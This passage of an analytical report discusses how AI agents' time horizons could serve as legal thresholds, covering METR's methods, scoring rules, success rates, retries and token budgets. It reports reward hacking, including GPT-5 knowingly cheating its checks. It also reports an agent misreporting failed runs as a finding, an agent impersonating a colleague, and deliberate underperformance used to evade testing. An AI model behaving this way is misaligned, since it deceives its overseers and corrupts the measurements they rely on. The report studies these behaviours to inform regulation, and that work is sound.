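A November report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), updated the figures to October. According to The Rundown AI's summary, unaided success rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated over those months, so part of the increase may come from choosing more suitable ones. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding for inference, the software that runs a finished model. A company that delegated more checking and less coding would therefore see a higher success rate even if its agents had not improved.

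METR's formula can turn OpenAI's two October success rates into a rough horizon. If each range of task lengths is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the agents succeed 46% of the time at about 2 hours 50 minutes and 35% of the time at about 5 hours 40 minutes. The log-odds of success therefore fall from −0.16 to −0.62 as task length doubles. The line through these points gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, both much shorter than a work week. The 80% figure is especially rough because it extends the line far below the shortest task in the data.

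### Where the 33 and 41 come from

The best-known estimate of this gap comes from the writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). Naam concludes that at 80% success, benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which he takes from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He infers that METR's chart, and forecasts built on it, badly overstate what AI systems can do in practice.

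Naam estimates the benchmark side of these ratios from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks, rather than taking it from METR's measurements. An estimated relationship between ECI scores and METR horizons is used to work out what METR would probably have found. The ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's internal result with an estimate for matching models. Naam also gives ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the same companies' results with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September.

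Dividing 26.7 hours by those larger ratios gives internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by OpenAI's published success rates, so the company side of the comparison seems sound. If the smaller ratios use the same internal horizons, the estimates for matching models are between six and seven hours.

METR's November results can be used to check that. Suppose the work week that Faisal reports is a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 5.5 times shorter than its 50% horizon, and Opus 4.6's was about ten times shorter. At similar ratios, the 80% horizon would be about four to seven hours, in line with Naam's estimates for matching models. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of well over 100 hours. So a gap of 20 to 40 times at 80% success is plausible, but gaps of 133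 and 177 times look too large, unless the best model in September was far ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

Naam lists critics' objections that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Anthropic has not published comparable data. According to its index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. This percentage can't be converted into a time horizon.

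A small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% time horizon. If 15% of the tasks that researchers assign are impossible, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, but only 59% to reach 50%. METR removes broken tasks from its suites, while a company's records include whatever its employees asked for.

METR does not appear to have answered Naam directly, but it accepts much of the criticism. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable labor, and reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. Naam acknowledges that METR understands the gap between its tasks and real work and has been working to improve its benchmarks. They disagree mostly about what the chart can predict.

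### Newcomers and insiders

Part of the gap may come from the people each scale relies on. METR's contractors need 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to repair METR's software, and recordings of 50 timed attempts show why. Kwa and colleagues found that, on short tasks, contractors spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the tasks, they spent over 25% of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to make a particular kind of network connection. A maintainer already knows these things, and also remembers earlier conversations about the code and the reasons for its oddities.

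OpenAI's classifier estimates how long a task would take "a human", which may mean a researcher who already knows the project. If so, and if METR's range applies, the job OpenAI puts at 12 minutes would take a newcomer between one hour and 3 hours 36 minutes. Naam's ratio of 33 between the benchmark horizon of about six and a half hours and OpenAI's 12 minutes would then shrink to somewhere between 2 and 7. METR's range comes from a small test on its own code and may not hold at OpenAI, and the classifier's estimates may already be for newcomers. But the choice of person could account for most of the gap between the two figures.

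Witkin, by contrast, thinks experts might shorten long tasks by a much larger factor than short ones, which would compress the range of task times and make AI progress look slower. If he is right, a legislature could not convert a limit based on newcomers' times into one based on experts' times by dividing by a fixed number. It would have to time both groups on tasks near the limit.

### When long tasks come apart

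Suites with longer tasks raise a problem with the idea of task length itself. Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as debugging a failing test, is almost impossible to share because each step depends on everything before it. People can share an eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, but awkwardly, because whoever writes the rules soon needs to know how the graphics work. Month-long projects divide much better. For example, one person can build an online shop's checkout while another builds its inventory panel. Projects that take years of work almost always need to be divided.

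Cotra suspects that many long software projects are really collections of tasks lasting a few weeks each. If that were entirely true, agents that could consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and keeping records while others did the pieces. A two-week horizon and a two-year horizon would then differ little in practice. A company could also keep every agent within an 80-hour limit while a team of them completed a six-month project.

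There is some evidence that agents have longer time horizons on precisely specified tasks. By March 2026, agents working from extremely precise instructions had built a web browser and a C compiler and had ported a large game to a new platform, all jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra estimates agents' horizon on this kind of software work at more than 100 hours, when the longest horizon on METR's suite was about 12 hours.

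Cotra doubts the extreme version. People on a project benefit from an understanding of the whole that task lists don't capture, and dividing a six-month project into pieces that don't need that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than a human team would. Many developers are already running experiments with teams of agents, which should show how far projects can be divided this way.

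METR does not count a bundle of small jobs as one task. For tasks of a month or more, this rule excludes much of ordinary software development. What remains may be unusual work, such as a mathematician spending a year on one conjecture. The top of the scale could then measure a different kind of ability from the middle, and a legal limit set there would depend on that ability rather than on whether an AI can do longer versions of the same jobs.

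One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team of people would need. A project that takes one programmer six months but a team only two weeks would count as a two-week task. Agents would no longer get credit for work that is merely large. But a regulator would have to pay whole teams to repeat long projects, and METR has struggled to time even single people on its longest tasks.

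## What counts as completing a task

A time horizon is calculated from passes and failures, so it depends on the rule that separates the two. Suppose the AI agent repairs the shop's order form and orders go through again, but it has pasted the same code into five places and left no notes for the next programmer. A program that places ten test orders would pass the repair. An experienced reviewer might send it back, and the owner might or might not pay for it. If this happened across a whole suite of tasks, the agent would have a different horizon under each rule, so a law with a limit in hours would have to specify which rule applies.

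### Automatic tests

SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects, uses programs to check results, as METR's suites mostly do. According to Epoch AI, the model receives a description of the problem and the unrepaired code, which it then edits. The grader runs tests that failed on the unrepaired code and should now pass, and tests that passed on it and should still pass.

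Scoring code by running tests is inexpensive, and two regulators who run the same tests on the same code will get the same result. But the tests can be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one specific change, so the tests can fail a correct solution that works differently. Tests can also be too lenient, because they check only what someone thought to check.

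METR's *Research Update* (2025) checked whether scoring by tests was too lenient on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the tests, and 38% of its attempts passed. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks and found that the projects could not have accepted any of them as they stood, including the four that had passed the tests.

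All four attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the tasks had originally taken. Some attempts that failed the tests were just as close to finished. One failed because it overlooked a special case, which would take about 20 minutes to repair, while another passed but needed about 30 minutes of repair. The tests measured whether the code worked, which was a poor guide to how much work remained.

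These were rough estimates by people outside the projects, and both projects have stricter standards than most software. The agent also used a basic scaffold. METR thinks better instructions might close part of the gap.

### Review by maintainers

For its next study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 code changes that AI agents had written for 95 problems. Most of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers said whether they would accept each change or ask for revisions, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

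The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so some rejections reflected differences of opinion between reviewers rather than bad code. METR corrected for this by dividing each agent's approval rate by 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into a score of 50%. Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, agents scored 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under automatic grading.

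METR also turned both sets of results into 50% horizons, using estimates of how long each problem takes a person.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

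A legislator could not use a fixed factor to convert one column into the other, because the ratio between them ranges from 2 for the oldest model to about 20 for GPT-5. The models' ranking also changes. GPT-5 is second by automatic tests but tied for last by the maintainers' decisions, mainly because its code was less tidy than the Anthropic models' code. A rule based on a named reference model would still have worked after METR changed its task suite, but it would not work after this change of scoring.

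The individual horizons are unstable because SWE-bench problems cover a narrow range of lengths and the curves extend beyond the data. METR treats only the large overall gap as a firm result. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

The agents benefited because the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally demand. But each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. A programmer writing at emptysqua.re asks how often human programmers get a change accepted on the first try. METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, and expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

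The reviewers' disagreements are a serious problem for a legal test. The gap between tests and review was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, and the last two projects had one reviewer each. A developer that lost its license after a review by one maintainer could reasonably ask for a second review. If reviewers reject a third of good human work, the regulator would also have to correct for that. Otherwise, no agent could reliably reach an 80% success rate, however good its code. Review would also be expensive because experts would have to read all of METR's roughly one thousand runs that passed the tests.

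### An employer's standard

An employer can judge any kind of work the way maintainers judge code. Epoch AI has tried this on its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how six models scored on the requirements that the organization would apply to a human employee. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

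Epoch treats 65% as a failure because it would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too few tokens (the units of text that models process), so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In another task, Fable 5.1 designed a chart so crowded that it communicated little, despite having many examples of Epoch's style to follow.

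In November, Epoch repeated the trial with newer models, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two ranked highest on Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the models do the simplest parts of the staff's work. If a regulator also retired each task once a system could do it, no system would appear to meet the standard.

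Other tests of whole jobs give similarly low figures. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, gives agents real freelance projects and measures whether a reasonable client would accept the results. A panel of 40 judges accepted 2.5% of the best agent's work (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). The best result was still below 5% in mid-2026 (HCAMag, *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*). On a separate test of office work, the top model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the tasks (The Decoder, *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*). Stronger models tended to meet the obvious requirements but miss details that required combining several sources.

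None of these trials produced a time horizon, because an agent that fails nearly every task has no task length at which it succeeds half the time. A limit based on an employer's standard might therefore not restrict any current system. That could change quickly, since a model that meets 95% of the requirements on every task completes none of them, but a small improvement could let it complete many at once.

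### Passing without doing the work

Reward hacking means passing the check without doing the task. If the shop's checking program only tests whether the message "order received" appears, an agent could make the form display that message without sending an order. Training that rewards agents for passing such checks encourages these shortcuts.

Some models seem to know that they are cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 in which an AI system reviewed the model's written reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. After a wider study of such cases, METR concluded that models are aware that cheating goes against users' intentions and do it anyway.

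METR checks for reward hacking before it calculates a horizon. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. A regulator that copied this procedure would want access to the model's reasoning. Without it, the regulator would probably miss some cheating and overstate the horizon.

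The regulator would also have to decide how to treat the hacks it caught. Suppose an agent attempts a task six times, with three legitimate passes, two failures and one hack. Its success rate is 67% if the hack counts as a pass, 50% if it counts as a failure, and 60% if the regulator discards the run.

METR's results page gives only each model's horizon after rescoring, so it does not show how much the rescoring changed it. The formula behind the horizons allows a rough estimate. If counting hacks as passes raised a model's success rate at its horizon from 50% to 55%, and raised its log-odds of success by the same amount at every other task length, GPT-5's horizon would grow from 2 hours 17 minutes to about 2 hours 55 minutes. Opus 4.6, whose success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer, would go from 12 hours to nearly 17. The same amount of undetected cheating would therefore distort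 the stronger model's horizon more.

Runs in which an agent finds an existing solution are harder to classify. In METR's 2025 comparison, the agent several times found the maintainer's finished solution on the public internet, although its instructions barred it from looking at later code. METR excluded these runs, which makes sense for a measure of ability, since finding an answer is much easier than writing one. But a shop owner whose freelancer found a free, working repair online would probably be satisfied. Someone worried about cyberattacks would also want to count a network break-in as completed even if the agent had found the attack online.

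### One run under two legal definitions

A statute could count a task as complete if a competent client would accept the agent's result without further work, or if the agent brings about the result the task describes, whatever the quality of the work. The first definition suits a law about replacing workers or relying on AI without checking it, and the second suits a law about dangerous capabilities.

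One run in the 2025 comparison passes under the effect definition but fails under the usefulness definition. The task was to write a function that splits text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. The agent's function passed all 26 of the maintainer's test cases and worked as well as the maintainer's version. But it was longer than necessary, did not use an existing function that did part of the job, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. The reviewer estimated that repairs would take 15 minutes.

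If the task had been to write a program that steals passwords, missing documentation would not have made the program less harmful. A law meant to limit danger that used the maintainers' standard would count this run as a failure and underestimate what the system can do. Automatic tests are closer to the right rule for such a law, and the finding that they overstate usefulness is a weaker objection. Overly strict tests are a greater worry, because they could fail a system that does the harmful thing in an unexpected way, and the law would then treat it as safe.

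An attacker can tolerate sloppy code only if the program still works. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment fails under both definitions because its main finding was wrong. The fake "order received" message also fails under both because no order goes through. A law meant to keep AI systems under human control should still require the tester to report such runs separately, because an agent that knowingly deceives its checker is a concern whatever its time horizon.

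A regulator could apply both definitions to the same set of reviews. METR's maintainers recorded why they rejected each change: poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, or failure to solve the problem. Under the effect definition, changes rejected for poor quality would pass, while those that didn't solve the problem would still fail. Whether damage to other code counts as a failure would depend on the task, since an attacker may not care about it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon under this definition would probably fall between the 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews and the 50 minutes based on automatic tests.

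The usefulness definition is also easier to manipulate. A developer that wanted a shorter horizon could train its agent not to write documentation, without reducing its ability to write working code. Testers would have to look for this mild form of deliberate underperformance. A customer could then restore the documentation with a paragraph of instructions, which would raise the system's horizon after the regulator had approved it.

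The usefulness definition, however, captures the point at which people stop checking the work, which the effect definition misses. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch partly automated its basic charts once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one. They expect people to hand over other tasks as models reach that standard. While an agent's work still needs 15 minutes of repair, someone has to look at it. A law that aims to preserve supervision could therefore use the usefulness horizon to decide where to require human review, and the effect horizon to decide which systems need a license.

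## Which success rate the law should use

Suppose the AI agent repairs the shop's order form correctly on one attempt in two. It can do a job that takes a freelancer two hours, but the owner would be unwise to let it work on the live site overnight. Whether a law should treat this agent as autonomous depends on how often a system must complete a task correctly to count as able to do it.

Changing the required success rate mostly changes when a limit takes effect. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long as 50% horizons, but that the two doubled every 204 and 207 days, respectively. If horizons now double every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, systems would reach 40 hours at 80% success seven to nine months after reaching 40 hours at 50%.

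### Carrying the GPT-5 curve to 99%

METR's formula gives a horizon at any success rate. On GPT-5's fitted curve, the log-odds of success fall by 0.565 each time the task length doubles. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to one, or log-odds of 4.6. To reach that level, the task length must be halved 8.1 times from the 50% horizon of 137 minutes. GPT-5's 99% horizon is therefore about 30 seconds.

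A different curve gives a different answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time that a task contains. An agent like this has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does, and its half-life is its 50% horizon, h. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is:

success = 2^(−t/h)

If a long task is a chain of subtasks and one failure ruins the whole, each added subtask lowers the chance of success, and doubling the task's length squares it. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord used this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice. For GPT-5, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a 99% horizon of 2 minutes.

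Ord's curve fitted METR's early results about as well as the logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Hamilton (2026) fitted the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, which has a second number that lets the risk of failure rise or fall during a task, and found that the risk fell for every model. In February 2026, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

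The table gives GPT-5's horizons on all three curves. The logistic and Weibull curves pass through both of METR's published figures, but the constant-rate curve passes through only the 50% figure.

| Success rate | Logistic curve | Constant failure rate | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34 hours | 7 h 35 min | 14 hours |
| 50% | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 25 min | 44 min | 25 min |
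| 90% | 9 min | 21 min | 8 min |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 2 min | 14 seconds |

The curves differ most in the top and bottom rows, where METR has the least data. Hamilton compared the logistic and Weibull curves on 14 models, and each fitted better for seven of them. When Ord compared the two curves fitted to METR's full data, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic's, but in this table it is half. The size of the gap therefore also depends on how the analyst draws the curves.

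A 99% limit could also rank systems in the wrong order. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, the 99% horizon is about 20 seconds, shorter than GPT-5's, although Opus 4.6 has much longer horizons at both success rates METR publishes. The two models' figures come from different versions of METR's suite, but the ranking reverses mainly because the Opus 4.6 curve is flatter, which partly reflects a few failures on very easy tasks.

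### Whether the risk falls as the agent works

Hamilton's finding would matter to anyone deciding how closely to supervise an agent. If the risk of failure really fell during a task, the shop owner could watch the first hour and then leave the agent unsupervised.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that a horizon curve cannot establish whether an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose the risk stays constant during each task, but the agent's half-life is ten hours on one kind of task and one hour on another. Among ten-hour tasks, nearly all its successes will be on the first kind. The combined success rate will therefore fall more and more slowly as tasks get longer, as it would if the agent's risk of failure fell as it worked.

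Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. Zhao applied this method to METR's data and found no model whose results showed the risk falling. The results pointed to a rising risk for the five strongest models on the 2025 suite and for most of the strongest models on the January 2026 suite. On the 2026 suite, however, the pattern disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on. Zhao also notes that an apparent rise could mean only that difficulty grows faster than human time.

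Two other papers also give reason not to trust an agent because it started well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the risk of failure accelerates with the number of steps, and that in some cases success falls sharply within sixteen steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI annotator trace 95 failed runs back to their first fault. The median first fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure typically came much later. An owner might watch such an agent for the first hour, see nothing wrong, and leave after it had already made the mistake that would ruin the job.

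### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

METR gives reasons for not going above 80%. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also be more sensitive to modelling choices and broken tasks. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure even a 95% horizon with confidence.

To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time on tasks of a given length, a tester would have to see it complete 299 unrelated tasks of that length without a failure. METR's January 2026 suite has only 228 tasks across all lengths. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the logistic curve from the Weibull at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 tasks.

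People might not meet the standard either. METR's March note cites research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. Hamilton's curve for METR's human contractors is much flatter than the curves for AI systems. If the contractors' 50% horizon is an hour and a half, that curve puts their 99% horizon at less than a tenth of a second. That doesn't make experienced programmers unfit to work alone, so an extrapolated 99% horizon would mean little as a statutory test of autonomy.

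METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a trend similar to the ones at 50% and 80%. That may be right, and it would help a forecaster. But a regulator deciding whether one product is legal needs to know how long the horizon is, and the curves in the table give lengths that differ by a factor of eight.

### The case for a high rate

The argument for a high success rate is that an owner who has to check every repair is still supervising the agent, even if it sometimes finishes long jobs. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that nobody had data at 95% or 99%. He thinks reliability is the main problem with generative AI and that a 50% chart doesn't address it.

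Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* ties the reliability an agent needs to how it is used. Moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant, because a person reviews the output. For an agent that handles customer service or manages a database alone, Princeton considers 90% success with unpredictable failures unacceptable. Its researchers tested 15 agents on two benchmarks and found that over 24 months accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. The newest models they tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, date from the first half of 2026, so current agents may do better. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), the paper behind the tracker, adds that the autonomy that makes agents useful also makes their failures damaging.

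If the law is meant to apply when people stop supervising an AI, it should use a success rate at which they would stop. But a horizon at a high success rate averages over all tasks of a given length, and users choose which tasks to delegate. A user who had learned which two-hour tasks GPT-5 completes every time could reasonably let it do them unsupervised, although they are nearly 300 times as long as its 99% horizon on the logistic curve. Users would probably have to learn this by experience, since researchers at Princeton found no consistent improvement in agents' ability to tell which tasks they will solve.

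A regulator could avoid the extrapolation by asking how often an agent succeeds on all of several runs. Zhao cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría, who used METR's data to find the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. That length is on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If every task of a given length had the same chance of success and the runs were independent, it would be nearly eight times shorter on GPT-5's curve. The measured gap is much smaller because an agent that solves a task once will often solve it again.

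Consistency alone would be a poor legal test, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Princeton's consistency score, (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task, is 1 both for an agent that always succeeds and for one that always fails. Princeton also corrected an earlier version of the formula, which gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all.

### The case for a low rate

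A commenter on Marcus's post pointed out that an agent with a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks is very useful when a person checks the results, keeps the good work and throws away the rest. It would be a disaster if its output went straight to customers.

Someone who can recognise a success and try again needs to succeed only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

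1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1 and n = 22, the chance of at least one success is about 90%. A user willing to run an agent 22 times can therefore get dependable results from one that fails nine times in ten. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about two hours, but its 10% horizon is 34 hours on the logistic curve. By this reasoning, a patient user could get it to complete most tasks of nearly a work week. A law based only on the 80% horizon would rate the same system at 25 minutes.

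An agent used this way is hardly autonomous in the ordinary sense, because a person starts each attempt and judges the result. But the person may do very little. Stealing a password may take a long time, while checking whether it works takes seconds. When checking is that easy, a program can do it, and the whole loop can run unattended.

### Where the retry formula breaks down

In METR's data, repeated attempts at a task are not independent, although the formula assumes they are. Near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on a third, and gets mixed results on the rest, so retries help only with the last group. If it succeeds half the time on those tasks, its overall success rate is 50% with one attempt per task, 58% with two, and at most 67% with any number. The formula with p = 0.5 would predict 99.9% after ten attempts. Nguyen and Fithian also found that results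 cluster by task in this way across the whole suite.

However, six or eight runs cannot show that an agent will never solve a task. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of success on each run will fail six times in a row 53% of the time. Some of the tasks that GPT-5 "always" fails may therefore be tasks it would solve on the tenth or twentieth attempt, and these matter most to a persistent attacker. More retries could thus raise the share of tasks it solves above the 67% ceiling. To rule out a one-in-ten chance with 95% confidence, a tester would need 29 failures in a row on the same task.

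Retrying in the real world is also difficult because failed attempts leave changes behind. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. A second attempt would begin with the renamed account still in the directory. Agents that restart from a saved state can also repeat actions they have already completed, including payments.

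In 56 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would repeat if restored to an earlier state. Restoring the state would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35. These numbers apply more to rollback than to fresh attempts, which might produce a better plan. They also rely on an AI annotator and older public collections of failures, but repeated faulty plans could plausibly explain why some tasks fail every time.

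Retries are therefore most valuable where success is easy to recognise, failures do little harm, and each attempt can start afresh. Searching a copy of a program for a security flaw meets all three conditions, but running a company's payroll meets none, since the first wrong payment already does harm.

### A rule with two lines

A statute could set two thresholds, a long horizon at a low success rate and a shorter horizon at a high one, and cover any system that crosses either. For example, the law might require a license for any system that can sometimes finish 100-hour tasks or nearly always finish eight-hour tasks. METR pairs two success rates in its own levels of concern.

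A threshold based on a low success rate would catch harms that need only one success, such as breaking into a network or writing a working attack program. One based on a high success rate would catch systems that people are likely to leave unsupervised or use to replace workers. Either rate could be the relevant one for an AI system that tried to evade its overseers. If a failed attempt would give the system away, it would need to succeed the first time, so the high rate would matter, but if nobody noticed its failures, it could keep trying, and the low rate would matter instead.

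The high line would miss an important group of harms, those caused by unreliable agents. A careless company might still put an agent below the line in charge of refunds, and Princeton found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common safety violation among the agents it tested. Princeton recommends minimum reliability standards before deployment, as in aviation. Such a rule would use the same measurements to restrict unreliable systems instead, barring them from unattended work until they were reliable enough. A legislature could have both rules, but it would then need to explain to developers why greater reliability first makes a product legal to deploy and later makes it subject to a license.

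Setting the low line by extending the fitted logistic curve would be a mistake, because the curve puts Opus 4.6's 10% horizon at about 480 hours, while the longest task used to fit it takes 30. A regulator could instead define both lines by counting runs. The low line would be the task length at which an agent solves half the tasks at least once, and the high line would be the length at which it solves half of them every time. The same runs could set both lines, provided the regulator fixed the number of runs per task and kept testing the long tasks that the agent had failed. In only six runs, an agent with a 10% chance of solving a task would have less than a 50% chance of solving it at least once.

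Counting runs would also make the low line harder to evade. A developer could evade a 90% line by training its agent to fail one task in eight at random, since a system that never reaches 90% success has no 90% horizon. This would barely affect the low line, because the agent would still solve most of the long tasks at least once.

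## Budgets, time limits, retries and tools in the test

An AI agent that can't repair the shop's order form with $1 of computing may manage it with $20, a second attempt or better tools, so its time horizon depends on what the tester allows. In a July note on measuring agents by cost, METR (2026) acknowledges that its time-horizon method doesn't fully specify how many tokens, how much computing for experiments or how much calendar time agents and people may use. If a statute also left these limits open, the tester could change the result several-fold without breaking any rule.

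### METR's own conditions

METR staff first use a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold for the new model and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, with a limit on tokens and time for each run. Separating the sets stops the staff from tuning the agent to the tasks that decide its score.

Afterwards the staff check whether the token budget was large enough. They can plot the horizon the agent would have had at each smaller budget, counting every unfinished run as a failure. If the line flattens well before the limit, more tokens would probably not have helped. The check is imperfect because some models submit their answers only when the budget is almost gone, so their progress doesn't show until then. Ord noted in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that METR had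 published such a chart for GPT-5 to show that it may have stopped the runs too early. GPT-5's published horizon of 137 minutes may therefore be too low.

METR told Ord that its headline horizons should show the best performance a model can reach, whatever the cost. A regulator might want to know that too, or might want to know the performance an ordinary customer could afford.

### Inference budget

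The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how the token budget affects time horizons on cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened one recent model's estimated 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and that of the strongest models from about 2 hours to about 14. Under a law with an eight-hour limit, the tester's choice between these budgets would decide whether the strongest models were legal.

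In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Even with the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

A fixed token budget that is ample for short tasks can be far too small for tasks near a legal limit. For each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens. It found that the tokens needed rise by a factor of about 1.6 to 2 whenever the time a human needs doubles. AISI also gives a steeper illustration, in which a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. No model finished AISI's simulated network attack, which it estimates would take an expert 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

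Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so the budget also affects how fast AI appears to improve. The Decoder reports that AISI's cyber horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

METR found a much smaller effect on its software tasks. The horizon barely changed when it raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens. METR's starting budget was already more than three times AISI's lower limit, and the model dates from November 2025, so the two results don't contradict each other. AISI adds that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and that they hardly helped on a set of medical questions. A regulator would have to check the effect for each model and each kind of task.

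Testers can also have a reason to keep the budget low. In a July comparison of ways to score agents, METR (2026) cites AISI's explanation that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, models would succeed too often for anyone to calculate their horizons. The cap keeps horizons measurable for longer by limiting the agents, so the results understate what they can do.

### Clock time

Under a time limit, an agent can do more on faster hardware, and its speed depends heavily on which company runs the model. Anthropic's Fast Mode does as much in two hours as the standard version of the same model does in five. A developer that wanted a short measured horizon could give the regulator access to a slow service.

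Time limits can also make a model look as if it has reached its ceiling. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, warn that a score may stop rising only because runs reach a time limit or a cap on the number of steps. They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, allowed 90 minutes for each call to a model, and repeated any run that exceeded that limit.

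A statute meant to cover general ability could require a time limit so long that no run reaches it. A statute meant to cover break-ins that must finish before defenders notice could set a real deadline and specify how fast the model runs. Either way, testers should tell the agent its limits, since a person plans a day's work differently from a week's. METR tells its agents how many tokens they have left.

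### Attempts

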